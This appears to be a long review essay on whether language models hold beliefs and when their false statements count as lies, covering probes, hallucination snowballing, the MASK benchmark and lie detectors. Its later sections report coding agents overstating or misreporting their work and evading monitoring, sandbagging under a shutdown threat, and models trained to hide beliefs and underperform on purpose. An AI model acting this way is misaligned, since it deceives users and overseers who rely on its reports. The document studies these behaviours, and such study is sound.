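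For case A, the equivalent would be to look for activity that represents a factor of 8,633 and see whether altering it changes what the model does afterwards. If there is no such activity, the model had not worked out the factors, though its weights might have been able to produce them.

### Facts that a model holds but hardly ever states

A model may also have a fact in its weights that it almost never puts into words. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in three open-weight models in *Inside-Out*. They gave a model correct and incorrect answers to a question, scored each one, and defined the model's knowledge of the answer as the proportion of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. For example, two acceptable wordings of the correct answer and eight incorrect answers make 16 pairs. If the correct answer scores higher in 12 of them,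 the model's knowledge is 0.75. The model knows the answer perfectly if the correct answer scores higher in every pair.

Gekhman and colleagues measure a model's "external" knowledge by scoring each answer with something an observer can see, such as the probability the model assigns to its words. They measure "internal" knowledge with a probe, a small classifier they trained to judge from the model's activations whether an answer is correct. If the internal figure is higher, they call the difference hidden knowledge. On average, the internal figure was 40% higher. In some cases, the internal scores ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model didn't produce it once in 1,000 attempts.

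Someone who can't recall a colleague's surname but recognises it in a list is in a similar position, and we would say that she had the name in her memory. The same description seems right for models when a fact can only come from training, such as a person's birthplace, because they couldn't have worked it out from the list of candidates.

With arithmetic, the same test would be misleading because it supplies the factors, as the questioner does in case C. Even for facts, the activations come from a pass in which the model was reading the right answer, so they don't show that the answer was active in another pass where the model was asked an open question and said something else.

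### Why readable information is not yet a belief

Hidden knowledge in this sense depends on a probe, and it is disputed whether the model believes what a probe can read. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that people can learn about wildlife from tracks in the snow, but nobody thinks the snow knows about wildlife. Likewise, a dictionary contains information without believing it.

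Especially with numbers, a probe can succeed even if the model hasn't worked out the answer. The activations for "8,633" must represent which number it is, or the model couldn't distinguish it from 8,634. But the number determines its factors, so a powerful enough probe could factor it into 89 × 97 itself. It would be right every time, whether or not the model had done any factoring. Researchers often use very simple probes partly because they can't do much computation of their own.

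A probe can also learn to detect something other than truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on activations from Meta's LLaMA 30b as it read true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. The probes were right 81 to 83% of the time on scientific facts they hadn't seen. Their accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, worse than guessing, on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". It reached only 53 to 60% even when the training data also included negated sentences on another subject and the test sentences without the negation.

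A probe that detected the model's view of what is true should have worked on sentences containing "doesn't". These probes apparently detected something else that correlated with truth in the training sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann list many possibilities, such as being true and commonly believed, or being true and containing no negation. Probes trained by a method that uses no labels did no better, with accuracy between 50 and 57%. The method looks for a feature that takes opposite values for a sentence and its negation. Truth is such a feature, but so is the presence of the word "not", which the probes usually detected instead.

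The deeper objection is that even a more accurate probe may extract a correct answer that the model itself never uses. As an analogy, Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them and buys shares according to his own bad predictions.

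They therefore endorse three conditions that Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 for a pattern of activations to represent something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the model must use the pattern in its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four requirements for a belief: accuracy, coherence with the model's other beliefs, uniformity across subjects, and use.

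Suppose a probe finds a pattern in case A that is usually active for composite numbers and is active for 8,633. That satisfies the first of Harding's conditions. The pattern would satisfy the third if it sometimes misfired, for instance by being active for a prime such as 9,677. The condition about use is harder to satisfy. The model said "prime", so the pattern can't have settled the answer in the obvious way. But a liar's belief doesn't make her tell the truth either. She uses it to decide what to avoid saying, and it affects her other behaviour, as when Martin changes the subject from university. So the tester would have to look for other effects. If the same model later had to choose a prime number for an encryption key and avoided 8,633, that would be some reason to think it believed the number was composite.

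Hofweber and colleagues add that an internal state is a belief only if truth is the standard it is meant to meet. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant. In a model that has only learned to predict text, internal states serve to improve prediction, and a false one serves that purpose perfectly well if people often write the falsehood. On this view, such a model has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. But companies usually train their chatbots further on human ratings, and if the raters reward truthfulness, the internal states can acquire truth as a standard and become beliefs.

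This argument relies heavily on what raters reward, and raters can only reward what seems true to them. Friedl and colleagues prove that training based only on feedback about a system's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct, because the system might instead learn to give the answers that people would judge to be true. For 8,633, the two aims would rarely conflict because people can check a factorisation, though a rater in a hurry might well accept the answer "prime".

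Hofweber and colleagues also propose to measure how strongly a model believes something by the probabilities it assigns to the next token. This would help to separate two versions of case A. If the model gave "prime" a probability of 95% just before answering, it believed that 8,633 was prime. If it gave "prime" 52% and "composite" 48%, it had hardly any view, and its choice of word was close to chance. In neither version did the model believe that the number was composite. However, the measure is sensitive to habits of wording, since a model may favour "yes" as the start of a reply for reasons unrelated to the number.

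### Whether measured beliefs guide behaviour

Researchers can also test the condition about use from outside, by checking whether a measured belief predicts what a model does. Smolin and Wilder had models make decisions as well as state probabilities. In one setting, a model read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which one player secretly works against the others. It had to state the probability that a particular player was the werewolf, decide whether to vote that player out, and decide whether to accept bets on it at various odds. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power that the researchers could get from all the other answers together.

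Weaker models were less consistent. They often needed to be more confident before they would act when the decision was described as a bet, even if the stakes were equivalent. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder examined for it. They think a model that shows this effect may still have a belief that guides all its decisions, without holding it as a definite probability.

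They also checked whether the models' decisions contained information about the truth that the inferred beliefs had missed. If a model voted out the werewolf more often than its inferred belief predicted, it would have been acting on something the measure hadn't picked up. The decisions of capable models usually contained little extra information, so at least in these settings, there was little sign that hidden, better knowledge was guiding them. A model with a reason to conceal what it knew might behave differently.

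A further experiment by Smolin and Wilder bears on when a model has a belief. They had two models each write five different pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just written. A model's decisions after one piece of reasoning predicted its probabilities after another to some extent, but they generally predicted its probabilities after the same piece better.

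A model therefore seems to hold some of its beliefs about a case in its weights and to form others as it reasons. For a question like whether 8,633 is prime, nearly all of the belief may form during reasoning, so the view a model states after working through the divisions is poor evidence of what it believed when it answered without doing them.

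## False statements that a model rejects when asked separately

People who suspect that a language model knew its statement was false often cite what it says elsewhere. For example, GPT-4 told a user that 13 is a factor of 9,677 but denied this in a new conversation, without being given any new information. A model can contradict itself for several reasons, most of which don't involve lying, although a contradiction like this looks like a sign that it knew the truth all along.

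### Errors that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could recognise

The example comes from experiments that Zhang and colleagues designed to elicit this kind of contradiction. Besides the 500 primes, they used two other sets of 500 questions. One set asked whether a US senator had ever represented a given state and attended a given college. Each question in the other set listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another. No such senator or route existed, so a model that answered "yes" would have to make one up to support its answer, just as a model that said a prime was not prime would have to make up a factor.

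The researchers didn't demand an immediate answer, but GPT-4 began with "yes" or "no" 96% of the time and ChatGPT 98%. Whenever a model answered wrongly, it went on to justify its answer. The researchers then asked the same model about the justification in a new conversation. For example, GPT-4 had said that the prime 10,733 equals 3 × 3,577, which is really 10,731. When it was asked separately whether 10,733 is divisible by 3 and was told to answer only yes or no, it said no.

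| Task | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims rejected later | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims rejected later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 68% | 37% | 75% | 93% |
| Senators | 31% | About two-thirds | 87% | 74% |
| Flights | 82% | 97% | 88% | 94% |

On average across the three tasks, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues use the term "hallucination snowballing" because one false statement leads the model to make others that it would not otherwise make.

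The result for primes is weaker evidence than it appears. When asked separately, ChatGPT affirmed most of its false factors. GPT-4 rejected nearly all of its own, but "no" was always the correct answer because a prime has no factors other than 1 and itself. GPT-4 had also answered "no" to most of the original questions, so a general tendency to answer "no" could explain both the errors and the corrections. The flight questions are better evidence because GPT-4 usually said "yes" when asked whether a route existed, then "no" when asked about the flight it had invented.

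Step-by-step prompting prevented most errors about primes and all errors about senators. On the flight questions, ChatGPT's error rate fell to 28% and GPT-4's to 4%. When GPT-4 still made an error, it rejected its own false claim in 55 of 58 cases. Errors could also spread from one reasoning step to the next. For example, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, and then made up a third. Step-by-step prompting seems to have prevented many initial mistakes but done little to stop a mistake from spreading.

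### Reasoning models and larger models

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to the reasoning itself in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*. They gave 2,500 questions to two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, one of which reasons at length before it answers. When an answer was wrong, a larger model looked for the step where the reasoning had failed. If that step contained a factual error, the larger model turned the fact into a separate question. In nearly 70% of the cases with an error, the small model had misstated a fact that it gave correctly when asked separately.

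Hu and colleagues conclude that the small model had the knowledge and that the surrounding reasoning misled it. The figure depends on the larger model's ability to find the right step, and a reasoning model can also put all its effort into a question asked separately. An error in the working also isn't yet an assertion to the user. It may later become part of one, but a model that makes such an error is much like a student who miscopies a number.

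Larger models don't necessarily snowball less. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked the claims in long factual answers from Qwen3 models of different sizes. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false right after a false claim as right after a true one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. Hard topics don't seem to explain this, because the effect remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed true and false claims. The paper's title is a little misleading, though, because on one set of questions the share of claims that held up rose from 37% in the smallest model to 75% in the largest.

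Chakrabarti also measured the models' uncertainty by how widely they spread probability over possible next tokens. Uncertainty rose at the first false claim but halved within one token, and after that the probabilities gave little sign of an error. This is more consistent with a mistake the model has absorbed than with a falsehood it is aware of, although a practised liar might also show no hesitation.

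### Producing an answer and checking one

Models are often better at judging a proposed answer than at producing one. Some answers, such as factorisations, take less work to check than to find. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found a similar gap for plain facts, which require no calculation. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. More reasoning made little difference, as one would expect if the model had trouble recalling the scores.

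Davidson and colleagues also trained eight open-weight models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models could recognise the right cure before they could name it. After further training on a different cure, the models named the new one when asked, but they would still accept the old one if someone suggested it. Because they would accept either cure, their acceptance was a poor guide to what they believed. A tester who asked only about the old cure might conclude that a model was lying when it named the new one.

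The mismatch is a matter of degree. *RankAlign* (2025) compares how strongly a model favours answers when producing them and when checking them. For Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the correlation between the two was 0.76 on questions such as what kind of thing a poodle is. The two kinds of judgment were clearly related but often differed.

The gap may also widen as models improve. *UQ* (2025) reports that models' ability to check candidate answers to hard questions grew faster than their ability to generate them, though the trend became less regular when more models were included. If the trend continues, better models will recognise a larger share of their own errors afterwards. A tester who counts every such error as a lie would then find models becoming less honest merely because they had become better at checking.

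### When a model's answer disagrees with a probe

A model's answer can also conflict with the output of a probe trained on its activations. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) examined such conflicts in two early language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using questions about general knowledge, science and everyday facts. For instance, a model might favour "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while the probe favours "no".

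Liu and colleagues distinguish three classes of disagreement between the model and the probe. In "confabulation", the model is confident and wrong, while the probe has low confidence. In "heterogeneity", the model is more accurate on some questions and the probe on others. In "deception", a term they put in quotation marks, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.

Most of the disagreements belonged to the first two classes, and neither looks much like lying. An unsure probe gives no reason to think that the model represented the truth but output something else. Such a probe may be more accurate on average only because it is less overconfident. In cases of heterogeneity, the probe can't simply be reading the model's actual beliefs, since the model's answers are sometimes more accurate. On the general-knowledge and science questions, the model was right and the probe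 wrong nearly as often as the reverse. For GPT-J on science questions, the model's answers were 84% accurate and the probe's 89%, but combining them gave 91%, apparently because each drew on information that the other had missed.

"Deception" was common only on the everyday facts. The models' own answers there were barely better than chance, and Liu and colleagues suspect that a better-worded question would have changed the results substantially. They also say that a confident disagreement is necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another. As with any probe, theirs may have detected information the model wasn't using. Models have changed too much for the proportions to apply to current ones, but the distinctions are still useful. Before calling a disagreement a lie, a tester should at least check whether the probe was confident and whether it is generally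 right where the model is wrong.

### Rival explanations of a rejected claim

GPT-4 may not have computed anything relevant before it said that 9,677 wasn't prime. If so, letting it reason first should prevent the error, as it usually did. That isn't conclusive, since asking a model to show its working might also make it more willing to tell the truth. Stronger evidence would be finding that, before the answer, its activations contained no result that bore on whether 9,677 was prime and affected what it did next. But a lack of computation doesn't fully explain why GPT-4 claimed that 13 was a factor, since it also had no room for written working when it rejected 13 in the new conversation.

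The model might have named 13 as a factor to stay consistent with the "no" it had already written. Language models learn to continue text plausibly, and a factor is a plausible continuation of "No, 9,677 is not prime." Researchers could test this by asking a model about primes it normally identifies correctly and starting its reply with "no". If the model then invented factors, the added "no" would be the cause.

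In a comparable test, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*) gave models a number for each word in a list and asked them to keep a running total as one word arrived per turn. The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier replies to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn, even though a reply counted as correct if it added the right amount to the previous total. Larger models were also affected, but versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before answering were not, even when every earlier reply was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those replies.

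In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) varied whether an error, such as "the answer is 3" in reply to 1 + 1, appeared to come from the user or from the model itself. Fourteen models without special training in reasoning were, on average, 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error appeared to be their own. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference, so the models were often able to correct the error. Reasoning models showed little difference between the two conditions.

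These experiments are good evidence that an earlier error can cause later ones, but the researchers inserted the earlier errors themselves. When Tsui presented models with mistakes they had actually made, as though a user had made them, the models caught only 4 to 11%, far below the 67% and 87% that Zhang and colleagues found. The errors were different, and finding a mistake in a whole solution is harder than answering a question that points to it. A figure for how many errors a model "could have recognised" is hard to interpret without a description of how the tester asked.

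Another possibility is that GPT-4 rejected 13 because checking one factor is easier than determining whether the number is prime. To test this, a tester could use fresh conversations and composite numbers of similar size, some with small factors and others with only large ones. If the model more often mistook the numbers with only large factors for primes, but judged proposed factors equally well in both groups, the difference in difficulty would be the likely cause. That difference would account for case C, where the model calls 8,633 prime but accepts 89 × 97. It also helps explain GPT-4's original "no", but not why GPT-4 then named a factor that it could have rejected.

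The explanation that best supports calling such a statement a lie is that something rewarded the model for making it. In that case, the model should give false answers only where they are rewarded, even when the other questions are equally hard. In *Tall Tales at Different Scales* (2023), Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues trained models to satisfy an automated judge that gave reversed verdicts on questions about fruit. The models learned to answer falsely about fruit, and the larger ones were better at confining their false answers to that subject. Nothing comparable seems to have rewarded GPT-4 for saying that 9,677 wasn't prime.

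A tester might also detect an incentive by removing it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to follow its answer with a separate confession, which is rewarded only for honesty, so admissions don't count against the model. In OpenAI's example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Tricking the grader has a higher expected reward when the model answers, but an honest confession has a higher expected reward afterwards if the chance of verifying it is above 50%.

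A model's confession to something it had denied suggests that the incentive affected its original answer. But the model confesses after giving that answer, and in response to a different question, so it may have noticed the problem only then. It would help to compare these confessions with replies to the same question, asked at the same point, when admissions are penalized.

These explanations can combine. When asked about 9,677, GPT-4 most plausibly guessed "no" and then produced a factor to fit that answer. It could have done both without believing that the number was prime.

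### When a contradiction is evidence of lying

Hofstätter and colleagues measure a model's beliefs in several ways, and they define a lie as a false "stated" belief that conflicts with the model's "revealed" or "accepted" belief. A model's stated belief is its answer to a direct question. Its revealed belief is the one implied by a choice, such as whether to suggest a banana or an apple to someone who needs potassium. It has an accepted belief if it acts as though it had observed something to be true and would act differently if it had observed the opposite.

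GPT-4's two answers about 13 are both stated beliefs, so the conflict between them doesn't make either one a lie by this definition. If someone asked GPT-4 to arrange 9,677 chairs in 13 equal rows and it replied that this was impossible, its revealed belief would conflict with its earlier statement, and the definition would make that statement a lie. But GPT-4 might have formed the belief only when it read about the chairs. The definition doesn't require a liar to have the belief when she speaks, though Joan's forgotten trip to Ghent suggests she must.

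Accepted belief is a better test in this respect. Suppose a model says John's car is red when a passage says it is blue, but says it is green when the passage says it is red. To keep avoiding the right answer, the model has to use what the passage says while producing its reply. Hofstätter and colleagues report many examples in which models trained by the biased judge adapted their false answers to the passage in this way. They give individual examples rather than a measured rate, but these examples are much closer to lying than a false statement that the model retracts in another conversation.

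Revealed beliefs can also conflict with each other. One trained version of GPT-3.5 insisted that bananas are green. It suggested an apple rather than a banana for a child who wanted to paint something yellow, but it suggested a banana to an artist who wanted some yellow in a still life. It is as hard to say what this model believed about bananas as it is to say whether Ben believes his bridge is closed. Hofstätter and colleagues found that models chose more consistently across related scenarios when they were larger or used more computation to answer, so this test may be less erratic for the best models.

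The same version of GPT-3.5 said that apples are square and, when asked if it was sure, replied that they definitely were. A tester who treated retractions as evidence of lying would suspect GPT-4 because of its mistake about 13, but might not suspect GPT-3.5.

### Agents that overstate their work

Models working as agents carry out long tasks with files and software, and often report on what they have done. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested 12 models on tasks that required reviewing a set of files. In 68% of runs, the agent didn't read all the files. In 80% of those incomplete runs, its report was misleading because it either falsely claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, add that the agents often claimed to have read everything.

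Tosato's test compares the report with the transcript and deliberately leaves out intent. The transcript shows which files the agent opened, so the evidence was in the same conversation. But the transcript may not state that the agent skipped a particular file. To discover this, the agent would have to compare the files it opened with those it was supposed to read. "I reviewed every file" can therefore be an underived falsehood, although the missing inference is easy and the agent has good reason to make it before reporting. An agent that only fails to mention the skipped files may mislead the user without asserting anything false.

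In some reports, an innocent explanation is less plausible. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. In one, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that it had converted the integration tests and didn't mention the removal. This resembles case B, because the agent had just written down what it left out. Even so, it may have thought the omission unimportant, since its reasoning also noted that most of the core functionality was intact.

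About 2% of the sessions contained severe overstatement of success, and about 2% contained severe attempts to evade monitoring, but these figures don't show how often the same agent did both. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Dongmei Zhang (2026) examined false or unsupported reports that agents had later admitted to, and found that overstated success was the most common kind. Because the sample included only admitted cases, it can't show how many other agents would have denied making such reports.

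An admission is also weak evidence that the agent knew its report was false when writing it. Like GPT-4 when asked about 13, the agent may have checked only after someone raised the question. It would be more incriminating if an agent reread the record, noted that its report was false, and then repeated the claim or deleted the evidence.

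## Which standard of knowledge honesty tests use

To count a model's lies, researchers have to establish what it believed when it made each statement. They usually ask the same question again without any incentive to answer falsely, and take the reply as the model's belief. This is a sensible test of whether a model remembers a fact. But if the question is whether 8,633 is prime, the reply may depend on how much working the model does before answering, so testers who allow different amounts of working can get very different lie rates from the same statements.

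### How MASK identifies a lie

The MASK benchmark, which Ren and colleagues published in 2025, contains 1,500 examples. Each has a proposition whose truth the testers know, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a scenario that tempts the model to misstate it. For most examples, the procedure has four steps:

1. The testers give the model a "pressure prompt" containing the scenario and record what it says.
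2. They ask about the proposition directly, three times, with no pressure. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they also ask two indirect questions to see whether the answers fit together.
3. Another language model reads the replies and notes which answer each one commits to. Vague remarks like "some people say" don't count as an answer.
4. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief from the neutral questions. If they differ, the testers record a lie.

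A model that dodges the question under pressure is evasive, and one whose neutral answers conflict or show ignorance has "no belief". Neither counts as a lie. Step 4 doesn't depend on whether the proposition is true, so a model could lie by accidentally saying something true, like the prisoner in Sartre's story. Ren and colleagues also require an intention to mislead, but they build it into the scenarios and don't check for it separately.

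MASK treats a belief as a disposition to give a certain answer under neutral conditions. This resembles Soysal's account, on which Ola believes something if she would quickly say "yes" when asked, but MASK doesn't require a quick answer and also tests whether answers are consistent. It does not check whether the belief was active when the model made its statement under pressure.

In one group of examples, the prompt itself tells the model a private fact and encourages it to give the user a false account. The testers ask no neutral questions for this group because they assume that the model believes what it has just read. The group makes up 27% of the 500 examples used for Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which are kept private to stop developers from training on them. So a single MASK score combines lies about facts in the conversation with lies about facts that the model stated elsewhere.

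The consistency check guards well against guessing. A model that answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would give five matching neutral answers one time in 16, and would contradict them under pressure in half of those cases, so the testers would record lies on about 3% of the examples. If they used only the three direct questions, they would record lies on 12.5%.

Occasional mistakes can distort the results more, especially in a stricter version of the test that Ren and colleagues also report, which runs each pressure prompt ten times and counts a lie if any of the ten statements contradicts the belief. Suppose a model has no tendency to lie but gives a wrong answer at random one time in ten. It would pass the five neutral questions on 59% of the examples, and the testers would record lies on about 6% of all examples in the ordinary version and 38% in the stricter one. Models probably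 make few such mistakes about well-known facts, but they could easily make them in arithmetic done without written steps.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Ren and colleagues highlighted ten leading models in 2025. The share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. None of the ten was explicitly honest on half or more of the examples. In the ten-run version, the share with a lie rose to 42.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 63.0% for GPT-4o.

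A low rate of lying doesn't always reflect honesty. The small model Llama 3.2 1B lied on 13.1% of the examples but was explicitly honest on only 13.9%. It was evasive or had no belief on the rest.

To validate the procedure, Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic verdicts matched their labels 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, with a question worded to remove the pressure. Its answers matched the verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases. This agreement is reassuring, although a model may notice that a statement was false only when someone asks about it.

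Scores have risen a great deal since then. In October 2026, the highest score on the Scale Labs leaderboard was 96.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking had 95.3%. The score is the percentage of examples on which the model did not lie, so it includes responses that were evasive or where the model's belief was unclear. These make up roughly 25 to 35% of responses across models.

### Whether MASK fixes the amount of reasoning

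Ren and colleagues set no limit on how much a model may reason before it answers either kind of prompt. The only reasoning setting they report is "low" effort for o3-mini. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, o3-mini scores 49.7% at low effort, 48.9% at medium and 46.8% at high. The margins of error are large enough that these differences could be due to chance.

The difference is clearer for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 72.3% without extended thinking and 82.1% with it. Thinking may have made the model more willing to tell the truth under pressure, or just more evasive. If the model also thought before the neutral questions, the beliefs the testers elicited may have changed too. The overall score can't separate these effects.

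The amount of reasoning probably has little effect on what a model believes about most of MASK's propositions. A model either remembers something about the US poverty rate or it doesn't, and Davidson and colleagues found that extra reasoning hardly helped GPT-5.4 recall basketball scores. But suppose the benchmark included the false proposition "8,633 is prime", and a model under pressure immediately said it was true. MASK would probably classify the model as honest if it also had to answer the neutral questions immediately, but as lying if it could do the divisions before answering them.

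At least one published test includes a question that needs calculation. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) gave models a chess position and asked which of two moves leads to mate in two. When the prompt described the model as a chess AI rated above 1800, the model chose the right move, a queen sacrifice. When the prompt threatened to shut the model down and delete its weights if its rating went above 1200, it chose a bishop move. Hopkins and colleagues give this as an example of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability.

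That may well be the right description. But to see that the sacrifice works, the model has to calculate that the king must take the queen and that a rook then gives mate. It could do this in one conversation and fail in another, particularly as the prompts differ in more than the threat, with only one telling the model that it is a strong player. A fairer comparison would describe the model the same way in both prompts, allow the same amount of reasoning, and repeat each prompt to see how often the model misses the move when it has no reason to.

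Hopkins and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested whether models change their answers to agree with a user. Adding a hint about the user's opinion sometimes changed an answer at random, in either direction, but their first labels treated every change towards the user's opinion as a lie. They had GPT-5 review the labels with full information about each case. The review changed about 25% of all labels, and 46% of the labels for one kind of flattery, in which a model judges text more favourably if it seems to be the model's own.

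### Knowledge in the same conversation or in any conversation

Testers also disagree about where a model has to show that it knows the truth. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute count a false statement as a lie only if the model knows the truth in the conversation where it makes the statement. They contrast this with a rule they attribute to two works from 2025, a study of dishonest models by Wang and colleagues and the *Liars' Bench* test set by Kretschmar and colleagues. Under that rule, a false statement is a lie if the model holds the contrary belief in any context. These can be called the same-context and any-context rules.

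One of the datasets in *Liars' Bench* fits this description. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes its prompts as a multiple-choice biology question with a statement that a correct answer will help the user make a biological weapon. A wrong answer counts as deceptive if the model answers correctly without that statement. The definition of lying in *Liars' Bench* doesn't include this test. It only requires that an AI state something it believes to be false, so two groups could agree on the definition and still label the same answer differently.

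von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, state the any-context rule most explicitly. They ask a model each question five times as an ordinary helpful assistant and call its consistent answer its "default belief". They then have it play one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. If the astronomer says that the Earth doesn't travel around the Sun, the model is lying by their definition, even though the statement fits the character perfectly.

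Their reason is practical, since a user who reads that the Earth stands still gets the same misinformation whatever happened inside the model. Cooney and colleagues instead want to know whether a lie detector can pick up the signal associated with lying. A model that doesn't know the truth in a given conversation may not produce that signal. So if a detector doesn't respond when the model plays the astronomer, the detector may be working badly, or the model may not know during the role-play that its statement is false.

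Honesty tests would be hard to run without any evidence from other conversations. As Smith and colleagues point out, a model that is keeping up a lie won't necessarily reveal it when questioned, so testers may have to infer what it believes from its answers in those other conversations.

### When a prompt changes the belief

That inference fails if the belief doesn't carry over from one conversation to the other. Smith and colleagues demonstrate this with Google's Gemini. Their system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. In a neutral conversation, Gemini says it is Gemini, so by the any-context rule it lies when it tells a user it is Qwen.

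Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself. When they told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it generally kept saying it was Qwen, and it gave up the claim only under long questioning with strong evidence or in response to contrived prompts. But when the system prompt told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, the same request was enough to make it state its real identity. The request also almost always got it to drop the characters in MASK's prompts. This is decent evidence that Gemini treated the plain statement that it was Qwen as information and the other prompts as roles, though it doesn't show what Gemini believed before anyone challenged it.

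Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by leaving out prompts that present new evidence for a falsehood. They also avoided obvious fiction, but Smith and colleagues found that larger and newer models mostly considered MASK's scenarios implausible as real instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing a Secret Service agent who has to reassure the president, added stage directions about its posture and facial expression. It may have been writing a story without trying to fool anyone.

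Hopkins and colleagues accept that a contradiction between conversations isn't necessarily a lie. A model that misstates the reason for a product recall while playing a company's press officer may hold a different belief about the recall in that role. If so, they note, some of their labels are wrong, and a detector trained on them may learn to recognise a change of context.

When a question requires calculation, a prompt can change the model's answer without changing its beliefs. The prompts in the biology dataset include an instruction to reply with only a single letter, which would prevent a model without hidden reasoning from working anything out before it answered. If a neutral version of an arithmetic question omitted that instruction, the model might contradict itself only because it could now calculate before answering. Testers would need to keep the instruction in the neutral version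 and remove only the threat.

### Thirteen models with hidden beliefs

Cooney and colleagues wanted examples of lies in which the model knew the truth. Researchers often train models to say false things for this purpose, but the training may change what the model believes or teach it to produce certain words automatically. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is not green. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

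They then trained 13 models, using seven designs and two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. (One of the 14 combinations didn't lie consistently enough to use.) In two of the designs, the model believes the user is a woman, or a man, but denies having any information about the user's gender. For example, the model that believes the user is a woman writes "je suis allée", with a feminine ending, when it translates "I went" into French. When a user asks directly whether it thinks they are male or female, it notes in its hidden reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, and then does so.

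Cooney and colleagues verified the beliefs in two ways. They kept only conversations in which the reasoning clearly showed the belief, which is direct evidence for the same-context rule. But they had trained the models on examples that included such reasoning, so the models might have been repeating learned phrasing. To check this, they gave some of the models new tasks, like the translation, where the belief matters but nobody asks about it. Among the models that hid the user's gender, the older version of Qwen acted on the belief in 60% of cases and the newer one in 78%. Neither figure had to reach 100%, since a model could often do the task properly without using the belief.

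Models of another design do badly on maths questions in English but well on those in other languages. On new maths problems, these models reasoned about underperforming 94% of the time. The lie Cooney and colleagues test is the models' denial of this behaviour. To tell that lie, a model only has to know how it behaves and needn't have solved any of the problems. So even this design doesn't test whether a model can lie about a sum it hasn't worked out.

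The detectors did much worse on these models than on models that had merely received instructions to lie. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies that a detector catches and the share of honest answers that it clears, so a detector that guesses scores about 0.5:

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe, which reads activations during the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
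| Did-You-Lie probe, which reads activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier that uses answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a language model that reads the hidden reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that were evident in that reasoning. They call the underlying problem circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a kind of lie detection. A test set that requires such proof will tend to leave out lies that nobody knows how to detect, including any in which the model worked out the truth without writing it down.

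Training doesn't fully explain the lower scores. When Cooney and colleagues instructed ordinary models, without training them, to hide the user's gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions method again scored close to chance. But the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so for that detector training is the more likely cause.

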